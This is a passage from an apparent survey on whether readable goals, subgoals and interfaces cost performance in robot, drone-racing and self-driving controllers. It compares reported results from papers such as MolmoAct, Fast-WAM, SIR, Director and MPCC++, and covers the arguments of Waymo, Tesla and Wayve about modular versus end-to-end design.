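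Latent reasoning can't be read without further analysis. Bai and colleagues found that LaRA-VLA's vectors for different parts of the reasoning form separate clusters, so an analyst could tell a vector about the target object from one about the movement, but not which object the vector represents. Even a method for translating vectors into words would have difficulty explaining MPCoT's actions, because each action comes from an average of several hypotheses and may not correspond to any one of them.

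## Subgoals drawn as paths, images or scene graphs

A sentence such as "move left" leaves out how far to move, how high and around what. Text can include numbers, such as the gripper positions in Zawalski and colleagues' reasoning, but a path or picture holds many more, in a form people can take in at a glance. A path or picture can therefore give the arm some of the geometry that, with a written subgoal, the arm would have to get from the camera images.

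### Paths on the camera image

*MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan et al., 2025) presents a VLA that draws a path before it moves. The path, or *trace*, is a line of up to five points on the camera image, from the gripper's current position to its position at the end of the task. Each point has two coordinates between 0 and 255. If the image covers a metre of table, neighbouring values are about 4 mm apart. A point on a flat image gives a direction from the camera but no distance, so before drawing the trace the model writes a coarse depth map, a 10 by 10 grid whose cells each hold one of 128 codes.

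Nobody drew the training paths by hand. Lee and colleagues had an existing vision-language model point to the gripper in every frame of the recorded demonstrations, then joined up the points from each frame to the end. Like the text labels for embodied chain of thought, these paths describe in hindsight what the arm did. The model learns to produce the depth codes $d$, the trace $\tau$ and the action $a$ in that order:

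$$p(d,\tau,a\mid o,\ell)=p(d\mid o,\ell)\;p(\tau\mid o,\ell,d)\;p(a\mid o,\ell,d,\tau)$$

The action factor also includes the observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$, so information from both can reach the action without passing through the trace. MolmoAct succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on LIBERO, slightly more than the 85.5% of π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. The two systems also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the trace contributes.

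A person can also draw a trace. In one test, the instruction was "pick up the bowl", but the table held a clean bowl and a dirty one. After the model chose one, people tried to redirect it to the other by drawing a line or rewording the instruction. Drawing a line scored 75% over 15 attempts, with partial credit for progress, and rewording scored 33 points lower. The person's line goes onto the camera image and doesn't replace the trace that the model writes. The model, which was trained on millions of images with such lines, produces the action directly, so the test doesn't show whether the arm follows the model's own traces.

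The reasoning version of the successor, described in *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), writes only the depth map before acting. To save time, it updates only the cells where the image has changed. It succeeded in 98.1% of attempts on LIBERO, compared with 97.2% for the version without a depth map. Chance would produce this gap of 18 successes in 2,000 attempts about one time in 17. Fang and colleagues consider the gain real because it was largest on the long tasks, where success rose from 93.2% to 95.4%. The depth map raised the time to compute ten actions from about 180 to 790 ms. Ten actions last one second on LIBERO, so a robot that computes while it moves could still keep up.

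A depth map shows how far away surfaces are, but not what the arm is about to do, so it isn't a goal. Readers of the original model's output could see a planned path, while the successor's output shows only part of what the model has perceived.

### Target images and generated video

A target image, which π0.7 can take as input, specifies the position and angle of every visible object. Training examples are easy to get because any later frame of a demonstration can serve as the target for an earlier one.

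*SAGE* (2025) combines target images with *scene graphs*, in which nodes stand for objects and edges for relations between them, such as "on" or "in". A planner turns the instruction into a sequence of graphs, one per step. For each graph in turn, an image editor produces a picture of the target scene, and the robot acts to make the real scene match it. A graph with the relation "bowl in drawer" is easy to check but doesn't specify where in the drawer the bowl should go. The picture shows one exact spot, even when any spot would do.

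*World action models* generate a short video of the next few moments as well as the actions. Producing the video is slow, so Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, tested whether a robot needs it at run time or benefits only from having trained on video. They built four policies from the same pretrained video generator. Three of them learned to predict future frames alongside actions, with the loss

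$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda L_{\text{video}}$$

and the fourth learned actions alone. The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

| Trained on video? | Generates video at run time? | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No (Fast-WAM) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Yes | Yes, together with the action | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Yes | Yes, before the action | 91.3 | 98.0 |
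| No | No | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Training on video added 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. Generating video at run time gave no consistent benefit: it lowered scores by up to 1.2 points on RoboTwin and raised them by up to 0.9 on LIBERO. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, the policy without video training succeeded in 10% of attempts. The policy that generated video first had the highest success rate of the four, but Fast-WAM finished faster and had a latency of 190 ms, compared with 810 ms for the video-first policy. The TacitVLA results on LIBERO-Plus followed much the same pattern for text.

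Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When the robot had to press a stapler, Fast-WAM succeeded in 90% of attempts in tidy scenes and 97% in randomised ones. The two policies that generated video succeeded in 50% to 57%, compared with 80% for the policy that never trained on video. When the robot had to move a stapler onto a pad, the video-generating policies succeeded in 81% to 89% of attempts, compared with 77% and 64% for Fast-WAM. This may be because pressing a stapler barely changes the picture, whereas a stapler in the wrong place is easy to see. If repeated training runs confirm these gaps, it might be best to generate video only for tasks that depend on where objects end up.

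### Scene graphs as the only view of the scene

A scene graph can also replace the camera image as the input to the action. Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, start with a graph of every object in view. Each node holds the object's coordinates in the image and a vector that a neural network computes from the part of the image around it. A second network scores each object's relevance to the instruction and keeps the $k$ highest, where $k$ depends on the task. The kept objects exchange information, and the policy receives the average of their final vectors $x_n$, weighted by their scores $w_n$:

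$$z=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{n\in\text{kept}} w_n x_n$$

The network discards the other objects before the nodes exchange information, so those objects can't influence the action. A person can therefore see which objects the policy used, but not what information it took from their vectors.

Mattes and colleagues tested this on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

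| Tasks | Images | Graph of all objects | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place (8) | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Doors (4) | 25.1 | 28.6 | 30.3 |
| Drawers (2) | 49.8 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Levers (3) | 23.7 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Knobs (2) | 7.3 | 14.0 | 16.5 |
| Buttons (3) | 17.0 | 18.8 | 21.8 |
| Insertion (2) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| All 24 | 14.81 | 16.98 | 19.50 |

Even SIR fails four times out of five, and it almost never completes a pick-and-place task, the most common kind in the set. The three lever tasks account for about two-thirds of its lead over images. Mattes and colleagues gave all the policies only fixed cameras to keep the comparison simple, which may partly explain the low scores. The graphs also drew on information that the image policy lacked, including the simulator's exact outlines of the objects and training labels for which objects mattered. The result shows that a graph can beat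 a weak image policy, but it is little evidence of how graphs would compare with image policies that succeed 90% of the time.

The test with distracting objects is more informative. When Mattes and colleagues added three to nine unfamiliar objects to each scene, the image policy lost 3.3 points on average, more than a fifth of its successes. SIR and the policy that received the graph of all objects both lost almost nothing. A version that selected objects without the labels lost 2.9 points. The robustness therefore seems to come from dividing the scene into objects, not from the selection that makes the graph short enough to read.

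The selected objects were sometimes surprising. When the task was to close a cabinet or microwave door, SIR kept little besides the robot's own parts, yet it did over 5 points better than the version trained without the labels. That version closed drawers in 81% of attempts but kept the drawer in its graph only 11% of the time. Mattes and colleagues conclude that doors and drawers appear in such predictable places that the robot can repeat a fixed movement without locating them. This is plausible, but the part of the image around an outstretched arm may also include some of the door, so the arm's node could still give the policy information about the door. Either way, a graph of this kind shows which objects feed into the action, but not what the robot is meant to do with them.

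### Following a subgoal and its errors

The most helpful kind of drawing depends on the task. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Perception and Action*, trained separate networks to predict boxes around objects, grasp positions, flat paths and paths with depth, then fed the predictions and camera images to a two-armed robot's policy. With perfect subgoals from a simulator, paths with depth were best for putting a peg in a hole, at 97% success compared with 87% for grasp positions. For assembling blocks, grasp positions were best, at 67% compared with 57%. A policy that received all four predictions averaged 69.6% over eight simulated and real tasks. Policies given short phrases such as "move the arm left" averaged 51.5%, and policies without any subgoal averaged 45.1%.

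Yang and colleagues also measured how closely policies follow their subgoals. Their *sensitivity score* is the average mismatch between the subgoal $E(o)$ and the path $\xi$ that the robot then takes:

$$SS=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{mismatch}(E(o),\xi)\big]$$

Despite the name, a low score means that the robot follows closely. The *robustness index* is the share of its performance that a policy keeps when the researchers add random noise of size σ to its subgoals. With $P_0$ for normal performance and $P_j$ for performance under the $j$-th of $m$ samples of noise,

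$$RI(\sigma)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P_j(\sigma)}{P_0}$$

A simple model shows why improving one of the two measures can worsen the other. Suppose a gripper aims at a weighted average of the subgoal's position and the policy's own estimate from the images, with weight $w$ on the subgoal. If the subgoal is off by $e$ and the estimate by $u$, the gripper is off by $we+(1-w)u$. Suppose also that the gripper tolerates an error of up to 10 mm, as in the example with bins. If only the subgoal is wrong, by 15 mm, a policy with $w=0.9$ is off by 13.5 mm and fails, while one with $w=0.5$ is off by 7.5 mm and succeeds. If only the estimate is wrong, by 30 mm, the policy with $w=0.9$ is off by 3 mm and succeeds, while the one with $w=0.5$ is off by 15 mm and fails. Following the subgoal closely therefore helps only when the subgoal is more reliable than the estimate.

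Yang and colleagues made a policy follow its subgoals more closely by giving extra weight in training to demonstrations that matched their subgoals. They tried this with three ways of combining subgoals and images: concatenation, merging the two at an early layer, and attention, which can change the weight on each subgoal from moment to moment. The sensitivity scores in the table are averages over the four kinds of subgoal.

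| Combination | Training | Sensitivity score | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ordinary | 0.218 | 0.86 |
| Attention | Weighted | 0.148 | 0.80 |
| Concatenation | Ordinary | 0.258 | 0.75 |
| Concatenation | Weighted | 0.185 | 0.51 |
| Early merging | Ordinary | 0.315 | 0.80 |
| Early merging | Weighted | 0.228 | 0.73 |

Weighted training made every policy follow its subgoals more closely but tolerate noise less. On four real tasks, it raised success by 10 points for attention but lowered it by 26 for concatenation, which had become very fragile. But the trade-off isn't fixed. Under either kind of training, attention did better than the other two methods on both measures, perhaps because it can rely less on a subgoal that conflicts with the images. Fang and colleagues prepared MolmoAct2 for similar errors by replacing 10% of the depth codes with random ones during training.

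Neither measure is enough to establish whether a subgoal guides the robot's actions. The sensitivity score has the same limitation as Foutter and colleagues' consistency score, and a policy that ignores its subgoals would have a perfect robustness index of 1.

### Goals that one network sets for another

The subgoals described so far came from labelled demonstrations. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the two-level arrangement that Nachum and colleagues analysed, the high-level network learns by trial and error which goals to set. HIRO, a method from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), states these goals as raw states. For a four-legged robot, a goal lists the desired position and orientation of the body and every joint. As *SHIRO* (2022) sets out, the low-level network's reward is

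$$r_t=-\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert_2$$

so the goal $g_t$ is a desired change in the state $s_t$, such as moving the body a metre to the right.

Such goals are only as meaningful as the state itself. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that HIRO did poorly when robots received simulated distance-sensor readings without their x and y position. A list of desired sensor readings is hard for a person to interpret, and it was a poor target for the robot too. Position coordinates helped with both problems, but someone has to supply them.

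*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) avoided that requirement with Director, an agent that learns its goals from camera images. Director trains a *world model*, a network that compresses what the robot has observed into a vector of 1,024 numbers and predicts how that vector will change. Choosing a goal among such vectors would be hard, so another network compresses each vector into eight symbols, each with eight possible values, which allows about 17 million goals. Every eight steps, a "manager" network picks a combination of symbols, the system expands it back into a vector, and a "worker" network earns reward for bringing the robot's state close to that vector.

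A person can read these goals because the world model trains a decoder to reconstruct camera images from its vectors, and the same decoder can turn a goal into a picture. The worker receives only the vector, so drawing the picture doesn't delay it. *H-JEPA* (2026) plans with learned vectors at several time scales but has no decoder. An analyst could train one afterwards, but the vectors might not contain enough detail for a recognisable picture.

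Most learned goals failed in Nachum and colleagues' experiments, but Director shows that they can succeed. With only a first-person camera and body sensors, its four-legged robot solved all four test mazes, while the same kind of agent without a manager solved only the smallest. Director needed 20% more computing time than that agent. It performed better when the worker also received the task reward, so limiting the worker to the manager's goals reduces performance somewhat.

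The pictures still need interpretation. In one maze, Director's goal was first a purple wall in the middle, then the object that gave the reward, and finally a brown wall behind the object. Heading for the brown wall made the robot step onto the object and collect the reward, but a person who saw only the last picture would think the wall was the destination.

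## Planned trajectories and object lists in drones and self-driving cars

A planned trajectory needs less interpretation than a picture of a wall because it lists where a vehicle should be at each moment. An engineer can plot it, check it for collisions and measure how closely the vehicle follows it. Drone racing is a hard test of whether specifying motion this precisely reduces performance, because a racing drone flies at the limit of its motors and a small error can end in a crash.

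### Racing with and without a planned path

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three ways of flying a drone through seven gates in a set order as fast as possible. Two use *optimal control*, in which the controller uses a mathematical model of the drone to find the best commands for the next short stretch of flight. It carries out the first command, then solves the problem again from the drone's new position.

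*Trajectory tracking* works to a timetable. A program first spends hours computing the fastest possible flight through the gates. In the air, the controller minimises the deviation from that plan over the next $N$ steps:

$$J=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\lVert x_k-x_{\text{ref},k}\rVert_Q^2+\lVert u_k-u_{\text{ref},k}\rVert_R^2$$

Here $x_k$ is the drone's predicted state (its position, velocity and orientation), $u_k$ is the command, "ref" marks the planned values, and $Q$ and $R$ weight each kind of deviation. *Contouring control* follows a path without preset times. It balances staying close to the path against making progress along it, so it can set the speed at every point.

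The third controller is a neural network with two layers and no path at all. It receives the drone's velocity and orientation and the relative positions of the corners of the next two gates, and outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation. Song and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a *gate-progress* reward:

$$r_k=\lVert g-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g-p_k\rVert-b\lVert\omega_k\rVert$$

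The first two terms measure how much closer the drone's position $p$ came to the centre of the next gate, $g$, in one step. The last term is a small penalty on the rotation rate $\omega$, and a collision subtracts 10 points. Over the approach to a gate, the progress terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the drone took. The reward therefore favours no particular route, and the drone earns more by getting through the gates sooner.

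All three methods used the same simple "nominal" model of the drone, either to plan and control or to train. The researchers tested them on that model with random changes to thrust and drag, on a more realistic simulation of the propellers' aerodynamics, and on a real drone. In simulation, they ran each controller from 50 random starting positions with a 40 ms delay. The table gives success rates, with average lap times in brackets.

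| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulation | 44% (4.92 s) | 76% (5.03 s) | 100% (5.14 s) |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 20% (5.34 s) | 100% (5.26 s) |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% (5.54 s) | 85% (5.35 s) |

On the nominal model, trajectory tracking produced the fastest laps and the learned policy the slowest. A plan computed for the exact drone being flown is hard to beat on speed, but it uses all the available thrust at every moment, leaving none to correct errors. At 20 metres per second, a drone that falls 50 ms behind schedule is a metre from its planned position. The controller then steers towards that position, even if this means cutting a corner and hitting a gate. Contouring control doesn't follow a schedule, which probably explains why it failed less often.

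The failures on the real drone overstate how much a planned path reduces performance in practice, because engineers would slow the drone down rather than accept them. Earlier researchers had done so on the same track. Trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit succeeded every time, at 6.12 seconds a lap, and contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert had tuned it beside the track. Those laps are 14% and 8% longer than the learned policy's 5.35 seconds.

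### Separating the objective from the method

The learned policy differed from the other two controllers in both training method and objective, so Song and colleagues varied these one at a time. They first used reinforcement learning to train a network on the tracking objective. In both simulations, the network followed the plan less closely on average than optimal control did. It still matched the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds on the nominal model, but both controllers failed on the realistic one. Reinforcement learning was therefore no better than optimal control at pursuing the same objective.

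Another experiment kept the learning algorithm and changed the objective. One network learned to track the planned trajectory and another to make progress through the gates. Neither was trained with randomised thrust and drag, which could have helped the learned policy in the main comparison. Both did well on the nominal model. On the realistic model, the tracking network failed, while the gate-progress network passed every gate with little loss of time. It flew closer to the centres of the gates, which left more room for error.

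Song and colleagues conclude that splitting the task into planning and control limits what a controller can do. When a gust pushes the drone off course, the best response may be a new route to the gate, but a tracking controller has to return to the old one. In learning theory terms, the fixed plan adds approximation error because it excludes the behaviour that would work best on the real drone.

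The experiments don't support the idea that the learned policy succeeded because it was opaque. The network that failed was just as opaque as the one that succeeded. The successful network also had a readable goal in one sense, since its designers specified which gate came next and rewarded it for getting there, but nobody could read its route beforehand. To test whether opacity contributed to its success, the researchers would have needed a transparent controller that also pursued gate progress. They had none because the objective isn't smooth enough for standard optimal control.

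### Plans that leave the controller some freedom

Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) built such a controller in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*. It makes thousands of random variations on its current commands and uses a physics model to predict where each would take the drone over the next 0.6 seconds. It then averages the variations, giving most weight to those that make the most progress. It only has to score the variations, so the objective need not be smooth. An engineer can read the objective as a formula and plot the predicted flight at every step.

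Zhao and colleagues compared gate progress with contouring control, using the same drone model and method of choosing commands. In simulation, gate progress was slower over three laps of a circle (7.47 seconds against 7.14) and a figure of eight (11.16 against 10.26), but slightly faster on the track that Song and colleagues used (17.16 against 17.43). On a small real drone, gate progress took 6.56 seconds against 7.13 for contouring control, but a conventional solver running contouring control was fastest, at 5.84. Removing the path therefore gave no consistent gain in speed. Because the simulations used only one drone model, they don't show whether the gate-progress controller would be as robust as the learned policy when its model is wrong.

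A learned policy can also contain an explicit plan. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network takes information about the gates as input and outputs a cost function. An optimal-control solver then finds the commands that minimise that cost over the next two steps. Reinforcement learning trains the network through the solver, rewarding progress through the gates. In a simulated gust with a force of 1.5 times the drone's weight, this system completed 83% of its flights, compared with 6.5% for an ordinary network and none for a tracking controller.

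The added robustness required more computation. Each command took 13.5 ms to compute instead of 0.5, and training took eleven and a half hours instead of 21 minutes. A five-step plan would have taken 37.5 ms, too long for a drone that needs a new command every 20 ms. From a two-step plan, a reader learns little more than the drone's next movement, and the network can change the cost function at any time, so the plan is explicit but not very informative.

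*MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) keeps the path but treats it as the centre of a tunnel, wide between the gates and narrow at each gate. The controller may fly the drone anywhere inside the tunnel. The table compares results from real drones of the same type on the same track.

| Controller | Source | Success (%) | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, tuned automatically | Krinner and colleagues | 59.3 | 5.67 |
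| Tunnel | Krinner and colleagues | 100 | 5.41 |
| Tunnel and learned aerodynamics | Krinner and colleagues | 100 | 5.38 |
| Learned policy | Song and colleagues | 85 | 5.35 |
| Learned policy | Romero and colleagues | 85.7 | 5.39 |
| Learned policy with a two-step plan | Romero and colleagues | 87.5 | 5.40 |

The first two controllers used the same drone model and the same automatic tuning, so the 41-point gain comes from the tunnel and a related rule about where each short plan must end. With the tunnel, using a readable path barely increases lap time. The perfect success rate is weaker evidence because it comes from only ten runs of three laps each. A controller that completes 85% of its runs would complete ten in a row about one time in five. The small difference between the two policies from Romero and colleagues is also uninformative, since their percentages could come from seven successes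 in eight and six in seven.

Engineers can adjust the tunnel's width, an option the learned policies lack. A narrower tunnel makes the flight safer and a wider one makes it faster, without any retuning. In exchange, the reader learns less than from a timetable, because a tunnel shows where the drone should stay but not the path it will take inside.

Krinner and colleagues used a program to try 600 settings of their controller's parameters in simulation and score them by lap time, so the controller indirectly benefited from the real objective of the task. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a study of drones that have to move an attached arm along a set course, identifies three widespread biases in favour of reinforcement learning: unequal access to the task's objective, to representative data for tuning, and to information about the course ahead. Part of the gap that Song and colleagues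 measured may therefore reflect how thoroughly each controller was fitted to the task.

Both approaches have continued to improve. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-based controller that uses its earlier laps to plan faster ones. On a real drone, it cut the tunnel controller's lap time by a further 6%. A learned policy from *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) flew a best lap of 5.10 seconds on a track where a champion-level pilot managed 5.19. The policy relied on 42 motion-capture cameras for its position, an aid the pilot didn't have.

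Learned control doesn't always perform better, either. In *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025), a single network that had to both hover and fly fast was significantly slower than a planned trajectory with a tracking controller. The two took about the same time only after the researchers limited the planned trajectory to the network's top speed.

A planned path can also guide a car without binding it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, gave a simulated racing car a precomputed racing line as part of its observations and rewarded it for staying close. A second stage of training then encouraged it to explore higher speeds. Together with limits on skidding, these methods improved its racing on two tracks. The line is readable, but because the car can leave it, the line only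 roughly predicts where the car will go.

### Object lists, road graphs and learned embeddings

Designers give a racing drone the positions of its gates, but a car on a public road first has to work out what is around it. Conventional self-driving systems divide the driving task into *modules* that pass readable descriptions to one another. A perception module turns the sensor data into an *object list*, which gives each road user's type, position, size, heading and speed. A *road graph* describes the lanes, how they connect, and which signals and stop lines apply to them. A prediction module estimates where the other road users will go, a planner chooses a trajectory, and a controller steers the car along it.

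The object list is a bottleneck like the four-bin message, because the planner must treat two scenes alike if they produce the same list. An entry that reads "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, standing at the kerb" could describe someone looking at a phone or someone waving the car through, though a good driver would respond differently to each. Engineers can add fields for gestures and gaze, but they have to think of each one in advance. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, for its article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

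*Learned embeddings* replace the list of fields with a vector of numbers, which the perception module produces for each object or region of the scene. Training determines what the numbers represent. The vector for a pedestrian might record the position of the head and arms if that helps the planner, but an engineer can't look up whether it does.

Modules can learn together, whichever interface they use. The usual loss, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) sets out, is a weighted sum of a perception loss and a planning loss, much like Grupen's sum for concepts and reward. If the perception module has weights θ and passes on an embedding $e$, the chain rule gives the effect of those weights on the planning loss:

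$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{planning}}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{planning}}}{\partial e}\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}$$

Training can therefore adjust perception to suit the planner. This is the strict meaning of *end-to-end*, and it doesn't require an undivided network. The same calculation works for readable numbers such as position or speed, because they vary smoothly. It fails for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to add a faint shape to the object list, just as it does for words.

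### How readable perception affects planning

Researchers have tested the value of readable modules by switching off their outputs in a trained system. *MAP* (2025) reports that this barely affected the planned trajectories of an existing driving model. The paper's explanation is that the planner had learned to make poor use of those outputs, but the test may also have been too easy. The paper cites earlier work in which the car's current motion was enough to produce competitive plans. A car travelling straight at a steady speed will usually continue to do so for the next few seconds, and a planner can predict that without information about the car's surroundings.

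*ParaDrive*, an earlier study of how to arrange the modules, suggests a third explanation. According to the summary in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), training the modules jointly improved their shared representation, but planning depended much more on some modules' outputs than on others'. A planner that reads the shared representation directly can get information without the object list, so removing the list barely affects its performance. The result shows that such a planner doesn't need the list at run time, but not how well a planner would drive with only the list.

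Learning to produce readable outputs can still help, as it did for TacitVLA's driving policy. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used existing perception modules only as teachers. A module that labels every part of an image taught the driving model to discard background irrelevant to driving. An object detector taught it to represent two scenes similarly if they contained similar objects and called for similar trajectories. The car then drove without the modules. All six driving models in the study improved on the NAVSIM benchmarks, one by 1.4 points and another by 1.0. The gains are modest, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement in all six models.

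Perception training can also interfere with planning. Detecting objects and planning a route may pull shared weights in opposite directions, as the concept loss and the reward did in Grupen's kitchens. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) reduces this conflict by training different parameters for the two kinds of task and then merging them. The method improved the results of a driving model called HiP-AD on the Bench2Drive benchmark, both in closed-loop driving and on recorded data.

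When *DriveMamba* (2026) enlarged the part of its model that handles perception and planning together, closed-loop driving improved but perception got slightly worse. The paper suggests that the model had learned to perceive what matters for planning instead of everything in view. This would make sense for driving, since a vehicle parked on a side street rarely affects the car's route. But a person who relies on the object list to understand the car may get a less complete list as the driving improves.

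A system can also keep a readable plan while dropping much of its readable perception. The planner in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on ParaDrive but leaves out the perception tasks that its designers considered non-essential. It still outputs a path and a speed, which a conventional controller turns into steering and braking. Someone inspecting this system can see the car's planned path and speed but has less information to explain them.

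These studies support readable perception as a training signal and give little reason to think that a planner needs it at run time. None of them makes the comparison needed to measure how much performance a planner loses when it is limited to a strict object list. That comparison would test two planners in closed-loop driving, with the same sensors, training data and size, one limited to the list and the other to embeddings.

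### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve say

Three competing self-driving car companies defend different approaches to readability. Waymo combines readable and unreadable interfaces. It says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* that its modules communicate through learned embeddings and train end to end, but also output objects, their attributes and road-graph elements in readable form. Waymo says it uses this readable output to check the car's decisions as it drives, run simulations efficiently, and score its driving for evaluation and further training. None of these uses requires the planner to rely on the readable output alone.

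Two networks feed Waymo's planner. A fast one combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects and embeddings. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. For example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the slower model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

A separate onboard system then checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, this system tests the trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if the plan breaks one or risks a collision. A trajectory suits this purpose because it describes the movement the car is about to make, which a written explanation may not. The check doesn't require anyone to understand how the planner arrived at the trajectory.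 But the checking system isn't fully transparent itself, since Waymo describes it as AI-based.

According to the same post, Waymo found that a large collection of specialised modules became impossible to maintain, and it now prefers fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant. But Waymo considers a single network that turns pixels into steering commands too risky, because people can't easily tell how the network makes decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has the most driverless experience.

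Tesla gave up the modular approach. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said in a talk quoted by Understanding AI that explicit modules had been "so much easier to debug", but he argued that their drawbacks were greater because "codifying human values was really difficult". A driver constantly weighs small risks against delay and discomfort, and it is hard to write a rule for every such choice. A network trained on human driving can pick up these judgements without anyone stating them.

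Wayve, a start-up founded in 2017, objects mainly to hand-engineering. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts its single network with the classical approach, in which engineers divide driving into components and design most of them by hand. Wayve argues that one network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. This claim concerns estimation error as much as approximation error, since rules written for one city may not hold in the next, while a network can learn from both.

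The systems may differ less than their makers suggest. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has said that a system can keep its modules and still be trained end to end, and that the industry has not settled whether it should have one component or several. A journalist at Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram of its network includes a "safety expert sub-system", and suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of a single model. Neither company has published enough detail to confirm this.

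Waymo reports that its cars have over 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is good evidence that a system with readable structures can drive well, but not that the structures are the reason. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, and the companies differ in their training data and in where and how they operate. No public data compare the two designs with these factors held equal, so the companies' records can't show whether a readable interface makes a car drive better or worse.

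## The argument that effective control is opaque

Tesla gave up explicit modules because good driving is hard to write down as rules. A stronger claim is that learned controllers work well because nobody can read them. If that were true, making a robot's real goal readable would always reduce performance. Many effective controllers are hard to read, but a third factor, such as the size of the network or the way it learned, could explain both their effectiveness and their opacity. A convincing argument must explain how opacity improves control. The three main candidate explanations are that a competent machine may have no internal goal to read, that it may depend on variables that have no names, and that it may gain capacity by mixing many features together.

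### Competence without an explicit goal

1. A machine can behave competently when its sensors drive its motors directly and no part of it represents a goal.
2. Building and consulting a representation takes time and introduces errors.
3. A machine in a changing world can afford neither.

Conclusion: the most effective controllers will contain no goal for anyone to read.

The argument that effective control is opaque comes from robotics in the 1980s. Earlier robots, such as Shakey at the research institute SRI, built a model of their surroundings, planned a path through the model and then followed it. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), their designers simplified the surroundings and used the most powerful computers available, yet the robots were extremely slow. One of them, the CART, failed because shadows moved during the day and disrupted its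 estimate of its position.

Brooks built robots in layers instead. Each layer is a set of simple circuits that link sensors to motors, and one layer's signals can block or replace another's. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes one of these robots, Allen. Its lowest layer treats every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which stops it from hitting things. The layer above makes it wander, and the top layer makes it explore distant places. Someone who watched Allen cross a room might say it was trying to reach the far wall, and Brooks considers such talk legitimate. But he denies that the robot needs any data structure that stands for the goal.

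Steam engines had a controller of this kind long before electronics. A governor keeps an engine's flywheel at a steady speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. If the hinges sit on the spindle's axis and the arms weigh almost nothing, the arms settle at an angle θ given by

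$$\cos\theta=\frac{g}{l\,\omega^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and ω is the rate of rotation in radians per second. With 30 cm arms, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 53 degrees at 70, so a modest change in speed moves the valve a long way.

A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a stored target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. The governor has no stored target and no sequence of steps. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to show how a mind might work without representations. Van Gelder's *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998) defends the general claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, in which quantities continuously influence one another, but treats the claim as an open empirical question.

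Critics reply that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the flywheel, since the angle tracks the speed and the valve responds to the angle. The philosopher William Bechtel also attacked van Gelder's reading in 1998, and the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) describes how his critique unsettled an admirer of the argument. Whichever side is right, the governor shows that a machine can lack an explicit goal without being opaque. It is one of the easiest controllers to read. Its target speed isn't stored as a number, but an engineer can calculate it from the arms and the linkage. Allen's builders could trace the robot's behaviour through its circuits in much the same way.

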